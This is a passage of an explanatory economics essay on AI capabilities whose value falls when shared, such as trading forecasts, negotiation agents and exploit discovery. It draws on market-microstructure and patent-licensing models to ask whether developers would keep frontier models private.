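# AI capabilities that lose value when shared, and the incentive to keep frontier models private

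## Which AI capabilities lose value when they are shared

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer. The developers that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, earn most of their money by charging people to use them. This suits everyone for most capabilities, because a translation, for example, is no less useful to one customer when other customers can get translations too.

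A few AI capabilities lose value as more people use them. A model that could predict tomorrow's share prices would be very valuable to a firm that had it alone, but if a thousand firms traded on the same forecast, they would move the price before most of them could profit. A developer with such a model might earn more by using it privately, or by sharing it with a few partners, than by selling it to everyone. If developers act on that incentive, they may never release some of the strongest models to the public.

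### Four ways to use a model

Developers mostly charge for access by the amount used, usually per token (a fragment of text a few characters long). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026 and had to disclose its finances to do so. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reports that roughly 80% of the company's revenue comes from enterprise customers, and that as of April more than 1,000 customers were spending at a rate above $1 million a year. Sacra, an investor-research site, puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier.

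Selling access to everyone is one of four things a developer can do with a finished model:

- Internal deployment: the developer's own staff use the model for real work, such as research, programming or, in principle, running a trading desk. The company keeps whatever the work earns and bears all the costs.
- Restricted access: the developer lets in selected outside organisations, in return for fees, a share of profits or something else it wants, such as data.
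- General release: any paying customer, or the public at large, can use the model, but it stays on computers that the developer controls.
- Open weights: the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, and anyone can download and run it. No one can take an open-weight model back.

Developers mix these. A company can sell one model to the public while its staff work with a stronger one.

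### Measuring the cost of sharing

Let V(n) be the total gain to all holders when n parties hold a capability, compared with when nobody does. If the holders are alike, each gets V(n)/n. The table shows three hypothetical capabilities, each worth $100 to a sole holder.

| Kind of capability | V(1) | V(2) | V(4) | Each of four holders gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful to every holder | $100 | $200 | $400 | $100 |
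| Fixed prize, split among the winners | $100 | $100 | $100 | $25 |
| Total shrinks in proportion to 1/n | $100 | $50 | $25 | $6.25 |

In the middle row, the holders split a fixed prize, so each holder's share falls as more parties gain the capability, but the total stays the same. Only the bottom row shows a scarcity-dependent capability, meaning one whose total payoff to its holders falls as more parties hold it.

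This difference affects a developer's incentive to sell. If a developer could charge every customer the full amount the customer gains, it would collect V(n). With the fixed prize, that is $100 whether it sells to one firm or four, so splitting the prize gives it no reason to limit sales. With the shrinking total, each new customer reduces the most it could collect. Real customers keep part of their gain, which favors private use, but they are often better than the developer at using the ability, which favors selling. Economists have formal models of this trade-off.

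V(n) counts only the value to holders. When traders compete away a mispricing, the people on the other side of their trades get fairer prices, so other people often gain when V(n) falls.

### Why the total falls

Competition is the most familiar reason a capability loses value when shared. Suppose a metal sells for 1% more on one exchange than on another, and traders can buy and resell $100 million of it a year. A lone trader who buys on the cheaper exchange and sells on the other makes $1 million a year. A second trader will accept a smaller margin to win business, which might narrow the gap to 0.5%. The two then make $500,000 between them, or $250,000 each. How fast such gaps narrow in real markets is an empirical question. Competition has the same effect in auctions. If only one bidder knows what an oil field is worth, that bidder can buy it cheaply, but two bidders who both know will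 push the price up toward its value.

Negotiating skill also loses value when shared, though the arithmetic differs. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had $100 to spend and could not step in once the bargaining started. The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model; in the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The mean price was about $20. A broken folding bicycle went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. Opus sellers averaged $24.18 against Haiku buyers and $18.63 against Opus buyers, but those averages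 may cover different goods, so the same-item figures are more reliable.

When a stronger agent bargains with a weaker one, its extra profit seems to come mostly at the weaker agent's expense. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports supply-chain bargaining between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 earned $931 as seller, and GPT-5-mini earned $562 as buyer. With the roles reversed, GPT-5.2 earned $824 and GPT-5-mini earned $680. Combined profit was about $1,500 in both cases. The disadvantage of having a weaker agent varies a good deal with the setting. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports that buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2% more than buyers in deals between two strong agents.

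So what does V(n) look like for a bargaining agent? Suppose N traders pair off at random, n of them have the strong agent, and a strong agent takes g dollars from a weak one. Two strong agents cancel out. The average number of mismatched pairs is n(N − n)/(N − 1), which gives

V(n) = g · n(N − n)/(N − 1).

This total rises until half the traders have the strong agent, then falls, reaching zero when all of them do. A developer that kept the agent for its own purchases would gain only on its own deals, so it would earn more by selling to many customers while many other traders went without it. The fall in V(n) when most traders have the agent is therefore a reason to limit sales, but not always a reason to keep the agent private.

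People who got worse deals in Project Deal mostly did not notice. Participants rated deals by the two models as about equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale), and of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. People who cannot see a loss have little reason to pay for a better agent, so this advantage might last longer than one in trading, where losses show up in the accounts. But the participants were volunteers making deals with colleagues, and companies with real money at stake may check their results more closely.

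Software exploits depend on secrecy for their value. An exploit is working code that uses a software flaw, and a zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Each holder who uses an exploit makes the software's maker more likely to notice and repair the flaw. A repair can make the exploit worthless to all holders at once, even if they have different targets and are not rivals. How long flaws stay secret varies widely.

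Only the first company to find a patentable invention or drug candidate gets the reward. If a patent is worth $100 million and each company's search costs $10 million, a single searcher nets $90 million. Five searchers net only $50 million in total because they spend more looking for the same patent, and four of them lose their $10 million. The law protects the invention even after the patent publishes it, so the ability to search needs to stay scarce only until one company has the patent.

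Signals also lose value when AI makes them easy to produce. Employers could once learn something about an applicant from a carefully tailored job application, because it took effort and skill to write. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines 5.8 million bids for about 114,000 jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short remote jobs. In April 2023, the site launched a one-click AI letter writer for subscribers on its higher plans. After the launch, the correlation between a letter's tailoring and a callback from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers could not tell which were which. Employers relied more on work history instead, and the correlation between callbacks and the site's reputation score rose by 22%.

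The users themselves gained little. Access to the tool raised the chance of a callback by 5.2%, an estimate that Cui and colleagues describe as not robust, and they found no change in total hiring or wages. Somebody gets each job with or without AI, so whatever the tool's users gain comes from other applicants and disappears once everyone has the tool, as on the bargaining curve. The study could not observe the start of that curve, the gain to a lone user, because a large group of workers got the tool on the same day. It also had to assume that the effect of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, had already settled. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) supports the main finding with data from the same marketplace. It finds that customised applications signalled ability before language models spread but were a much weaker signal afterwards.

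### Hard cases

Whether a capability loses value when shared depends on how it is used and in which market. Someone who uses a model to translate a foreign contract for their own reading seems to lose nothing when a neighbour does the same, and V(n) grows with every user. But a translation agency sells translations, so when every agency has the same model, prices drop and customers get most of the benefit. A workable test is whether the holder would still gain if every rival and every counterparty had the ability too. The contract's reader would still gain, but the agency might not.

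Whether the ability to find software flaws loses value when shared also depends on how it is used. A company that uses it to fix its own code benefits no matter how many others do the same. An attacker who uses it to stockpile exploits loses them as soon as defenders get an equally good model. The same model can serve both purposes, and selling it widely makes it more valuable for fixing code but useless for stockpiling exploits.

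Mathematical proof is harder to classify. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude. According to The News International's *Anthropic's stock market debut overshadowed by AI's claim to solve maths mystery* (2026), he worked for six weeks with a version of the model that is not public. But the proof is written as computer code, and a program can check every step, so nobody needed access to the model to confirm it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports running all 175,187 files from the published archive through such checks without an error.

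Whoever first proves a famous conjecture is rewarded only if the proof is published. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of this one, and its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) ties the award to correctness and to "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", which a secret proof cannot win. Prestige and the attention of customers and recruits also depend on publication. Anthropic published the model's output without releasing the model. It had done the same in August, when its *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) presented a lesser result on the same problem from an unreleased research version of Claude.

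The value of the publicity is unknown. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut the day before the announcement, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), so that sum doesn't measure the proof's value. Publishing also has a drawback, because rivals can use what they read. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge's timeline of the work starts from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. A developer racing to prove a particular theorem has some reason to hide its intermediate steps, even if it plans to publish the proof. A developer with a price forecast would have to hide the forecast itself, at least until it had traded on it.

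### The argument for withholding

The argument that developers will keep their best models to themselves goes beyond V(n). It has six premises:

1. Developers spend more than they earn, and investors will not cover the difference indefinitely.
2. Developers cannot cut costs much, because a company that stops training better models drops out of the race.
3. They cannot raise prices much either. Customers switch easily, many tasks do not need the strongest model, and competitors catch up in perhaps 6 to 12 months, partly by distillation (training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one).
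4. In some industries, above all trading and perhaps drug discovery, the best model would bring very large profits.
5. In those industries the total value of an edge shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. A sole user gets the largest total and also keeps the part that a paying customer would have kept.
6. Developers can run such businesses themselves, or find partners who can.

The conclusion is that they will use their strongest models in-house or with partners, and sell the public something weaker.

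The claim about losses now looks weak, at least for Anthropic. The company's prospectus shows a net loss of $80.7 billion, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the loss to accounting, since the company's rising share value forced it to revalue notes that investors held. Its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion. Sacra puts its third-quarter operating loss at $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion, which is close to breaking even. The argument can still hold without large losses, because a profitable company would also rather earn more, and financial distress only makes the need more urgent.

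The claims about particular industries need the most evidence. The 1/n rule is a guess about how quickly a capability loses value as more people hold it. A simple price gap may close almost entirely when a second trader arrives, while a bargaining agent can become more valuable as many people adopt it before its value falls. The potential revenue also needs checking. Proponents put the trading industry's net revenue at about $200 billion a year, and Sacra estimates that Anthropic's sales were running at $80 billion a year by the end of October 2026. On these figures, a trading arm would need more than 40% of the industry's net revenue to outearn Anthropic's existing business, although a developer could try to run both.

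Quick imitation also limits the profit from keeping a model private. If competitors match a model within a year, its developer has less than a year to set up a trading operation and make money from it. Withholding the model helps somewhat, since outsiders cannot distil a model whose outputs they never see, but it does not stop rivals from matching it through their own research.

Specialists may run these businesses better than AI developers can. Companies that own shopping centres, for example, usually let the space to shopkeepers, who are better at keeping shops. Proponents of withholding reply that trading has high margins while most shops have low ones, and that developers can hire traders; many people at AI companies used to be traders. This is a fair reply for trading if the scarce ingredient is the model rather than the data, the capital or the speed of execution. It is much weaker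 for drugs, because a promising molecule still has to get through years of clinical trials, which a better model for finding molecules does not by itself shorten.

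## The economics of using, licensing or selling an edge

The 1/n rule comes from Abramovitch (2026), a former quantitative trader, who stated it without deriving it in *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*. Economists have studied closely related questions for decades, using models of traders with private information and of inventors who license patents. In these models, the total can fall much faster or much slower than 1/n, and the owner of an edge can sometimes sell it widely at almost no loss.

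### How trading profits fall as more firms know the same thing

Most of this work builds on a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. Its simplest version has one asset and a single round of trading. Three groups take part:

- Informed traders, n of them, know what the asset will turn out to be worth, v. Everyone else knows only that v follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ.
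- Noise traders buy or sell for reasons that have nothing to do with v, such as a need for cash. Their combined order, u, is random, with mean zero and standard deviation s.
- Market makers take the other side of all these orders. They see the total order, y, but not who sent which part of it. Competition among them drives the price to their best estimate of v.

With normal distributions, that estimate is a straight line, p = m + λy. The slope λ measures how far each unit ordered moves the price.

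An informed trader who orders x, while the other informed traders order X in total, expects a profit of x(v − m − λx − λX). A larger order earns the margin on more units but worsens the price of all of them. The profit is highest where v − m − 2λx − λX = 0. The n traders are alike, so X = (n − 1)x, and each of them orders

x = (v − m) / [λ(n + 1)].

Market makers anticipate this. The total order is y = nx + u, and for the price to be their best estimate, λ must equal the slope in a regression of v on y, which is Cov(v, y)/Var(y). Substituting for x and solving gives

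λ = (σ/s) · √n/(n + 1).

Market makers break even on average, so the informed traders gain exactly what the noise traders lose. An order of u moves the price against the noise traders by λu and costs them λu², which averages λs². The total profit of the informed traders is therefore

V(n) = σs · √n/(n + 1).

In Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 3*, a single informed trader earns half of σs. Lukyantseva's *Alternative data market regulation* (2020) solves a more general version in which traders can misread their data, and its result reduces to the same formula when they read the data perfectly.

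| Informed traders | Total profit (σs = 1) | Total, compared with one trader | Total under the 1/n rule | Each trader's profit, compared with one trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 94% | 50% | 47% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.29 | 57% | 10% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |

In a single round, the total falls far more slowly than 1/n. A second holder reduces it by only 6%. When there are already many holders, their number must quadruple to halve the total.

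Total profit falls slowly because market makers adjust to the competition. A lone trader pushes the price halfway to v, and n traders push it n/(n + 1) of the way. If λ stayed fixed, total profit would be proportional to n/(n + 1)², which is close to 1/n for large n. But λ falls, because competing traders together place larger orders for the same mispricing, so market makers infer less from an order of a given size and move the price less. The informed traders can then trade more at each price, which recovers part of the profit they lose to competition.

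Sharing an edge destroys more of its value when traders can trade repeatedly. Kyle also studied a lone trader who can trade many times before the information becomes public. As Vives (2009) explains in *Price and information dynamics in financial markets*, this trader buys slowly so that the information enters the price gradually. With continuous trading, the lone trader earns σs, twice the one-round profit for the same amount of noise trading. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, gave the same information to several traders. Each trades quickly because a rival would otherwise take the profit first. As the time between rounds shrinks to zero, all the information enters the price immediately and λ goes to zero, so the traders' profit disappears. This happens with as few as two traders, and 1/n is then much too optimistic.

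That collapse depends on the traders knowing exactly the same thing. Vives describes later work in which each trader has a somewhat different signal and may hold back, hoping that the others will reveal what they know. Back, Cao and Willard (2000) found that, from some date onward, prices in such a market contain less information than they would if a single trader had all the signals.

A developer that sells an AI model to trading firms could face either situation. Two firms that ask the same model to read the same earnings report will probably get similar forecasts and race each other to trade on them, while firms that add their own data will get different forecasts. The gain from patience may also be small. In another theoretical model that Vives covers, a lone trader who receives fresh information every period trades on it quickly. A trader who uses an AI model to read each day's filings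 is closer to that case than to a trader with one long-lived secret.

### Why some edge survives

If competition removed every trading profit, nobody would pay to gather information, and prices could not reflect it. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, concluded that markets must settle at an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". Prices only partly reflect what informed traders know, and the profits from trading on the remaining errors pay for the research.

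Suppose σs in Kyle's formula is $1 billion a year, so a lone trader would earn $500 million, and the capability costs each firm $20 million a year to build and run. Firms enter as long as they can cover that cost. With 12 firms, each earns $22.2 million before costs. A 13th would reduce this to $19.8 million, so entry stops at 12. Together the 12 firms earn $266 million before costs and spend $240 million on the capability.

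Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies that skilled traders keep an edge, but that almost all of what it earns goes to cover their costs. This supports withholding less than it may seem to, because it leaves open whether an AI developer would earn much more than its costs. To do so, the developer would need to forecast much more cheaply than other firms, or reach its forecasts well before them.

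### Trading on information or selling it

Someone with valuable price information can trade on it, sell it to a few buyers or sell it to many. Admati and Pfleiderer (1986), in *A monopolistic market for information*, studied a sole seller facing many small, risk-averse investors. If she sold them all an exact forecast, their trades would push the price to the true value and the forecast would be worthless. García and Urošević (2011), in *Noise and aggregation of information in large markets*, summarise the solution, which is to sell every investor a less precise forecast.

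Cespa (2007), in *Information Sales and Insider Trading with Long-lived Information*, calculates how much a seller should blur a forecast by adding a separate random error to each buyer's copy. In the notation above, the best precision (one divided by the variance of the error) is s/(γσ), where γ is the buyers' tolerance for risk. Buyers with a higher tolerance for risk get vaguer forecasts because they would otherwise trade heavily and reveal the information. More noise trading hides the buyers' orders better, so the seller can give them more precise forecasts.

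At this level of blurring, the price is as accurate as it would be if one risk-neutral trader had kept the information, and orders move it equally far. But the seller's revenue, which Cespa gives as (γ/2) · ln(1 + V(1)/γ), is less than half of V(1), because ln(1 + x) is less than x for positive x. Buyers who dislike risk pay less for a blurred forecast than it would earn on average, so an owner who can bear the risk does better by trading.

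García and Urošević find that if noise trading is small relative to the number of investors, the best newsletter to sell is as vague as possible. They point to studies showing that real investment newsletters contain little information.

In 1988, Admati and Pfleiderer revisited the problem using Kyle's model and a limited number of buyers. According to Lukyantseva, they found that the owner should sell to one buyer or trade on the information herself when buyers are risk-neutral and receive the same signal, which is consistent with the table above. They also found that she should sell to several buyers if they are risk-averse, because they can share the risk.

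Lukyantseva adds another reason to sell to several buyers. In her model, funds buy the same dataset but make independent mistakes in interpreting it. Let c be the variance of those mistakes divided by the variance of v. If n equally good funds buy the dataset, their total profit is proportional to √(n(1 + c))/(n + 1 + 2c), which is highest when n = 1 + 2c. If the funds make no mistakes, the best number of buyers is one. If c = 2, it is five, and five buyers together earn 34% more than one would. An AI model that each customer applies in its own way resembles such a dataset, so its developer might want a few customers. A developer that sells finished forecasts has more reason to choose only one.

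The buyer in any such deal has to trust that the forecasts are good before seeing them, and that the seller won't quietly sell them to someone else. An owner who trades on the forecasts herself doesn't have to give anyone these assurances. Lukyantseva assumes that an enforceable contract ensures exclusivity.

Cespa's main result concerns sales over time. Price information is a bit like a durable good, since a buyer can use it in several rounds of trading. A company that sells durable machines competes with the machines it sold earlier, and an information seller has the same problem. In Cespa's two-period model, investors who bought a forecast in the first period will pay for a second only if it makes the first partly obsolete, so the seller makes the first forecast vaguer and the second much more exact. Someone who trades on the information directly has no past customers to compete with and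 can release it more slowly. When information is long-lived, private use therefore gives the owner tighter control, and prices end up less accurate than if the owner sold it.

Machine makers can avoid this problem by renting out machines instead of selling them. Cespa notes that information can't be rented, because a buyer who has seen a forecast keeps it. An AI developer can't take back a forecast either, but it rents out the model that produces forecasts, and it can raise the price or end access whenever it likes.

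### Licensing for a fee or a royalty

Research on patents covers the same choice in product markets, where the way the owner charges matters a great deal. Suppose customers will buy Q units of a product at a price of p = 100 − Q, and each unit costs 60 to make. An inventor who does not make the product finds a method that cuts the unit cost to 20.

Economists call the new method a drastic innovation because a single firm using it would maximise its profit by charging 60, and firms using the old method can't make a profit at that price. If n firms have the new method and each chooses how much to produce, each makes 80/(n + 1) units and earns a profit of 6,400/(n + 1)².

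If the inventor charges an upfront fee, she can collect at most the industry's whole profit, which is 1,600 with one licensee, 1,422 with two and 1,200 with three. She should therefore license only one firm.

Alternatively, she could charge a royalty of 40 on every unit. A licensee's cost is then 20 + 40 = 60, the same as before the invention. If the industry has n firms and all of them take a licence, they produce 40n/(n + 1) units in total, and the inventor collects

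40 × 40n/(n + 1) = 1,600 × n/(n + 1).

| Licensees | Price with upfront fees | Most that fees can raise | Price with a royalty of 40 | Royalty revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 1,600 | 80.0 | 800 |
| 2 | 46.7 | 1,422 | 73.3 | 1,067 |
| 3 | 40.0 | 1,200 | 70.0 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 27.3 | 529 | 63.6 | 1,455 |
| 100 | 20.8 | 63 | 60.4 | 1,584 |

With a royalty, every extra licensee adds revenue, and a hundred licensees bring in almost as much as one would pay as an upfront fee. This is because the royalty keeps each firm's cost high enough that competition can't drive the price down. Sen and Tauman (2018) proved in *Patent licensing in a Cournot oligopoly* that, for a wide range of demand curves, an owner who charges royalties does best by licensing every firm, while one who charges upfront fees usually limits the number.

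In a small industry, the inventor earns even more by charging both a fee and a royalty. With four firms and a royalty of 30, the price is 60 and each firm earns 100 before any fee. A firm that refused the licence could earn only 4 with the old method, so each would pay a fee of up to 96. The inventor collects 1,584 in fees and royalties, compared with 1,280 if the four firms pay only a royalty of 40. Sen and Tauman cite a 1984 study of corporate licensing in which 46% of deals combined fees with royalties, 39% used royalties alone and 13% used fees alone.

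The product's customers gain nothing from this kind of wide licensing, because with a royalty of 40 the price never drops below the 60 that a lone licensee would charge. A developer could therefore make a capability available to everyone and still keep most of its value, provided it can charge for each unit of output.

*Licensing of a Drastic Innovation with Product Differentiation* (Doganoglu and Inceoglu, 2010) showed that an owner who licenses an innovation for both fees and royalties earns more by not also making the product, because its own factory would in effect pay no royalty and would undercut the licensees. This is an argument against selling an AI model to an industry while competing in it, but it only applies where the owner can charge an effective royalty.

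### Why a price per token captures trading gains poorly

A price per token works like a royalty when customers use tokens in proportion to what they sell. A translation agency, for example, needs about twice as many tokens to translate twice as many pages. The model's developer can sell to every agency, and competition among the agencies won't reduce its revenue as long as no rival developer offers a similar model for less.

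A trading forecast takes the same number of tokens whatever the size of the bet. Suppose a model can analyse an earnings report for $20 of tokens, and trading on the result earns 1%. A customer who invests $10,000 makes $100, while a fund that invests $100 million makes $1 million. If the developer raises the price tenfold, to $200, it loses the small customer and still gets only 0.02% of the fund's gain.

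A price per token is also charged too early to limit the size of trades. A royalty leads a manufacturer to produce less because it is due on each additional unit, whereas a trader has already paid for the tokens when deciding how large an order to place. For trading, a price per token therefore acts like an upfront fee, which favours having few licensees.

A share of the profits would track the gains much more closely. But a trader who keeps 70% of the profit places the same order as one who keeps all of it, so profit-sharing doesn't soften competition either, and the developer gets a share of a shrinking total. To copy the royalty in the example, the developer would have to charge for each share or contract traded, so it would need to see its customers' trades, which trading firms guard closely.

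Having to charge everyone the same price can also lead a seller to exclude weaker buyers. In Lukyantseva's example, one of two funds is much better than the other at interpreting data. If the seller can set a separate price for each, she earns 0.358 (again with σs = 1) from selling to both and 0.354 from selling only to the better fund, so she sells to both. But the weaker fund would pay only 0.025, so if both had to pay the same price, selling to both would earn her just 0.05, and she would sell only to the better fund. AI developers with public price lists are in a similar position, although they can negotiate separately with large customers.

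*How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* gives two reasons to doubt that developers will start charging for intelligence instead of tokens, as some people expect. It's hard to tell what a given answer is worth to a customer, and most customers would accept a slightly weaker model for much less money. This is probably right for ordinary work, but a trading firm competing with rivals might pay a great deal for a slightly better model, though it would want exclusive access.

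### When several developers own the same edge

When an edge has two or more owners, each has a reason to license it that a sole owner lacks. *Licensing the Market for Technology* (Arora and Fosfuri, 1999) separates two effects of granting a licence. The revenue effect is what the licensee pays. The rent dissipation effect is the profit the owner loses because it has another competitor. A sole owner bears all of that loss, but when there is a second owner, part of it falls on the rival.

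The numbers from the product example show the difference. Suppose the owners make the product themselves, and a licensee hands over its entire profit as a fee. A sole producer earns 1,600. If it licensed one competitor, it would have two profits of 711, or 1,422 in total, so it keeps the method to itself. Now suppose two companies each own such a method and can license one more firm each:

| | B keeps its method | B licenses it |
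|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its method** | A 711, B 711 | A 400, B 800 |
| **A licenses it** | A 800, B 400 | A 512, B 512 |

A earns more by licensing whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both therefore license and earn 512 each, when they could have earned 711 each if neither had licensed. They would both gain by agreeing not to license, so they have an incentive to collude. Arora and Fosfuri point to the chemical industry, where Union Carbide licensed its plastics technology so freely that critics accused it of hurting the whole industry's profits, including its own.

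The one-round trading model gives the same reversal. If a lone holder takes on one partner and collects all of the partner's profit, its total profit falls from 0.50 to 0.47. If two firms already have the edge and one of them adds a partner on the same terms, that firm's profit rises from 0.24 to 0.29. With continuous trading on identical information, the reversal no longer matters, because two holders have already destroyed the edge.

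Arora and Fosfuri also find that research laboratories license more than large manufacturers do, because a laboratory has no sales of its own to lose. A developer without a trading desk is in the same position. Once it has a large trading desk, it has more to lose from selling the same capability to others. All this depends on rivals having a comparable model, so the length of a developer's lead matters a great deal.

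### The bundling problem

An AI model comes with all its abilities at once, so a developer that withholds it to protect one edge gives up the income from the rest. The model that forecasts share prices also writes software, answers customers' emails and summarises contracts, and customers pay for those abilities too. A patent, by contrast, covers one invention, and its owner can license it without giving away anything else.

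That income is large. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that developers may well keep their best models private, but concedes that this would probably "demolish" their revenue from selling access. It also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea, saying, "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

Developers can try to separate the valuable ability from the rest in three ways:

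- Filters block certain requests or answers. They work best when the valuable use looks different from ordinary use. A request for working exploit code is fairly recognisable, though people who defend software sometimes need it too. A request to interpret an earnings report is not, because accountants, journalists and traders all make it.
- Tiers keep the strongest model private and sell the next one down. Abramovitch expects this for trading. It is simple, but the public model is then weaker at everything, and customers may go to a competitor.
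- Special versions give selected customers abilities that the public version lacks. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes both companies as moving toward selective access for their strongest cybersecurity models, so that they can control these models and still earn money from them.

Trading is probably the hardest case for filters and special versions, because a trading edge can come from reading and reasoning better than other models, which is also what ordinary customers pay for. If the edge comes from additional training on market data, the developer can much more easily leave it out of the public version.

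Big Technology suggests that a developer could also sell products instead of access to its model. On this view, a developer with a long lead should sell its model at a high price, and one with no lead should concentrate on products. A developer with a narrow lead might keep its best model for building products that competitors can't match. It would retain some of the general income, since the public could still buy what the model makes, but many of its present customers would become rivals.

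### When withholding pays

These considerations fit into one comparison, for a given period such as a year. Let

- V(1) be the most that an expert sole user could earn from the edge, and V(n) the total for n customers after a general release;
- q be the fraction of V(1) that the developer would manage to earn itself;
- K be the cost of running that private business, including computing power that could have served customers;
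- t be the fraction of V(n) that the developer could collect from its customers;
- B be the profit from everything else the model does, if the developer releases it whole;
- k be the fraction of B that it keeps by selling a filtered or weaker version instead;
- F be the cost of making that version and of policing the separation.

Withholding brings in qV(1) − K + kB − F, and general release brings in tV(n) + B. So withholding pays when

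qV(1) − K − tV(n) > (1 − k)B + F.

Keeping the edge private makes economic sense if the gain exceeds the ordinary business that the developer loses plus the cost of separation.

In the earlier hypothetical, a lone trader earns $500 million a year and 100 traders earn $99 million in total. Suppose the developer is 80% as good as an expert, spends $100 million on the business and could collect 5% of its customers' trading gains. The left side is then 400 − 100 − 5, or $295 million. If the model's other uses earn $10 billion in profit and separation costs nothing, withholding pays only if the public version still earns more than 97% of that profit. If all the trading figures were ten times as large, the threshold would be about 70%. With no public version, withholding would pay only if V(1), the lone trader's earnings, were at least about $17 billion a year, a twelfth of the $200 billion that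 proponents give as the trading industry's net revenue.

The speed at which V(n) falls has little effect on this comparison. If competition among 100 customers eliminated the whole edge, the left side would rise only from $295 million to $300 million, because the developer could have collected little of their gains anyway. The comparison depends mostly on how much of its ordinary profit the developer can keep while it withholds the edge.

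The speed matters much more when the developer chooses among private arrangements. Suppose trading partners would pay the developer 70% of their profits and cover their own costs. In the one-round model, four partners would together pay $280 million, slightly less than the $300 million the developer would earn by trading on its own. If the four had identical information and traded continuously, they would pay almost nothing. An exclusive partner with an expert's skill would pay $350 million, more than the developer's own trading desk would earn. That amount would replace qV(1) − K in the condition.

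## How fast trading profits fall, and whether AI developers could capture them

Whether a developer gains by keeping a trading edge private depends on how much it could earn while no one else had that edge, and how quickly competitors would take that profit away. Alpha is investment return beyond what the market or known risks explain. Alpha decay is the fall in a trading method's alpha over time, especially as others adopt it. Firms rarely reveal how their secret methods perform, so the best evidence comes from methods that became public on a known date.

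### When a trading method becomes public

Finance researchers often publish patterns that seem to predict which shares will do well. One well-known pattern is that shares that have risen for a year tend to keep rising for some months. Anyone can trade on it by buying shares that have risen and short-selling those that haven't, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 such predictors. Compared with the period covered by the original studies' data, returns were 26% lower after that period ended and 58% lower after publication.

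Two things could cause such a drop. Researchers try many patterns and publish the most impressive, so part of the original return was luck and would have disappeared even if nobody had read the study. The rest of the drop could come from readers who traded on the pattern. McLean and Pontiff separate the two by looking at returns after a study's data ends but before it is published. Few traders know about the pattern then, so the 26% drop in that period mostly reflects luck. It is an upper limit on luck because some traders will have seen drafts or found the pattern themselves. The further drop of 32 percentage points after publication is the estimated effect of informed trading.

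Suppose a pattern earned 1% a month in the original study. On these averages, it would earn 0.74% a month in the gap before publication and 0.42% afterward. If 0.74% was the genuine return, making the pattern public removed 43% of it. Under the 1/n rule, the loss would be nearly total. The one-round formula from the previous section, √n/(n + 1), gives a 43% fall with only ten traders.

However, these are returns per dollar invested, and V(n) is a total. If traders had $100 million invested in the pattern before publication and $1 billion afterwards, their combined monthly gain would have risen from $740,000 to $4.2 million even as the return fell. So the result shows that publication hurts traders who were already using the method, but it doesn't show that all users combined earn less. Traders may also be unable to collect some of the remaining return, since it was highest among shares that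 are risky or expensive to trade.

Later studies have cast doubt on both halves of the split. Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020), in *Replicating Anomalies*, tested 452 published patterns while giving less weight to very small companies, and 65% failed the usual test of statistical significance. That would mean luck, and shares too small to matter, explain more of the published results. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the Globe*, examined 241 patterns in 39 countries and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Traders elsewhere may face higher barriers, but something else about the US market, such as falling trading costs, may also have caused part of the decline there.

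### A language model that reads headlines

A language model is a different kind of method, because people can buy it without understanding how it works. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) tested GPT-4, OpenAI's frontier model that year. They collected roughly 159,000 headlines about 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024 and asked the model whether each was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term, or whether it didn't know. The model's training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have memorised what the shares did next.

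One headline from December 2023 reported that the health insurer Cigna had given up trying to acquire a rival, Humana. A commercial scoring tool rated this as good news for Humana, but GPT-4 rated it as bad because Humana's shareholders had lost the prospect of a takeover at a high price.

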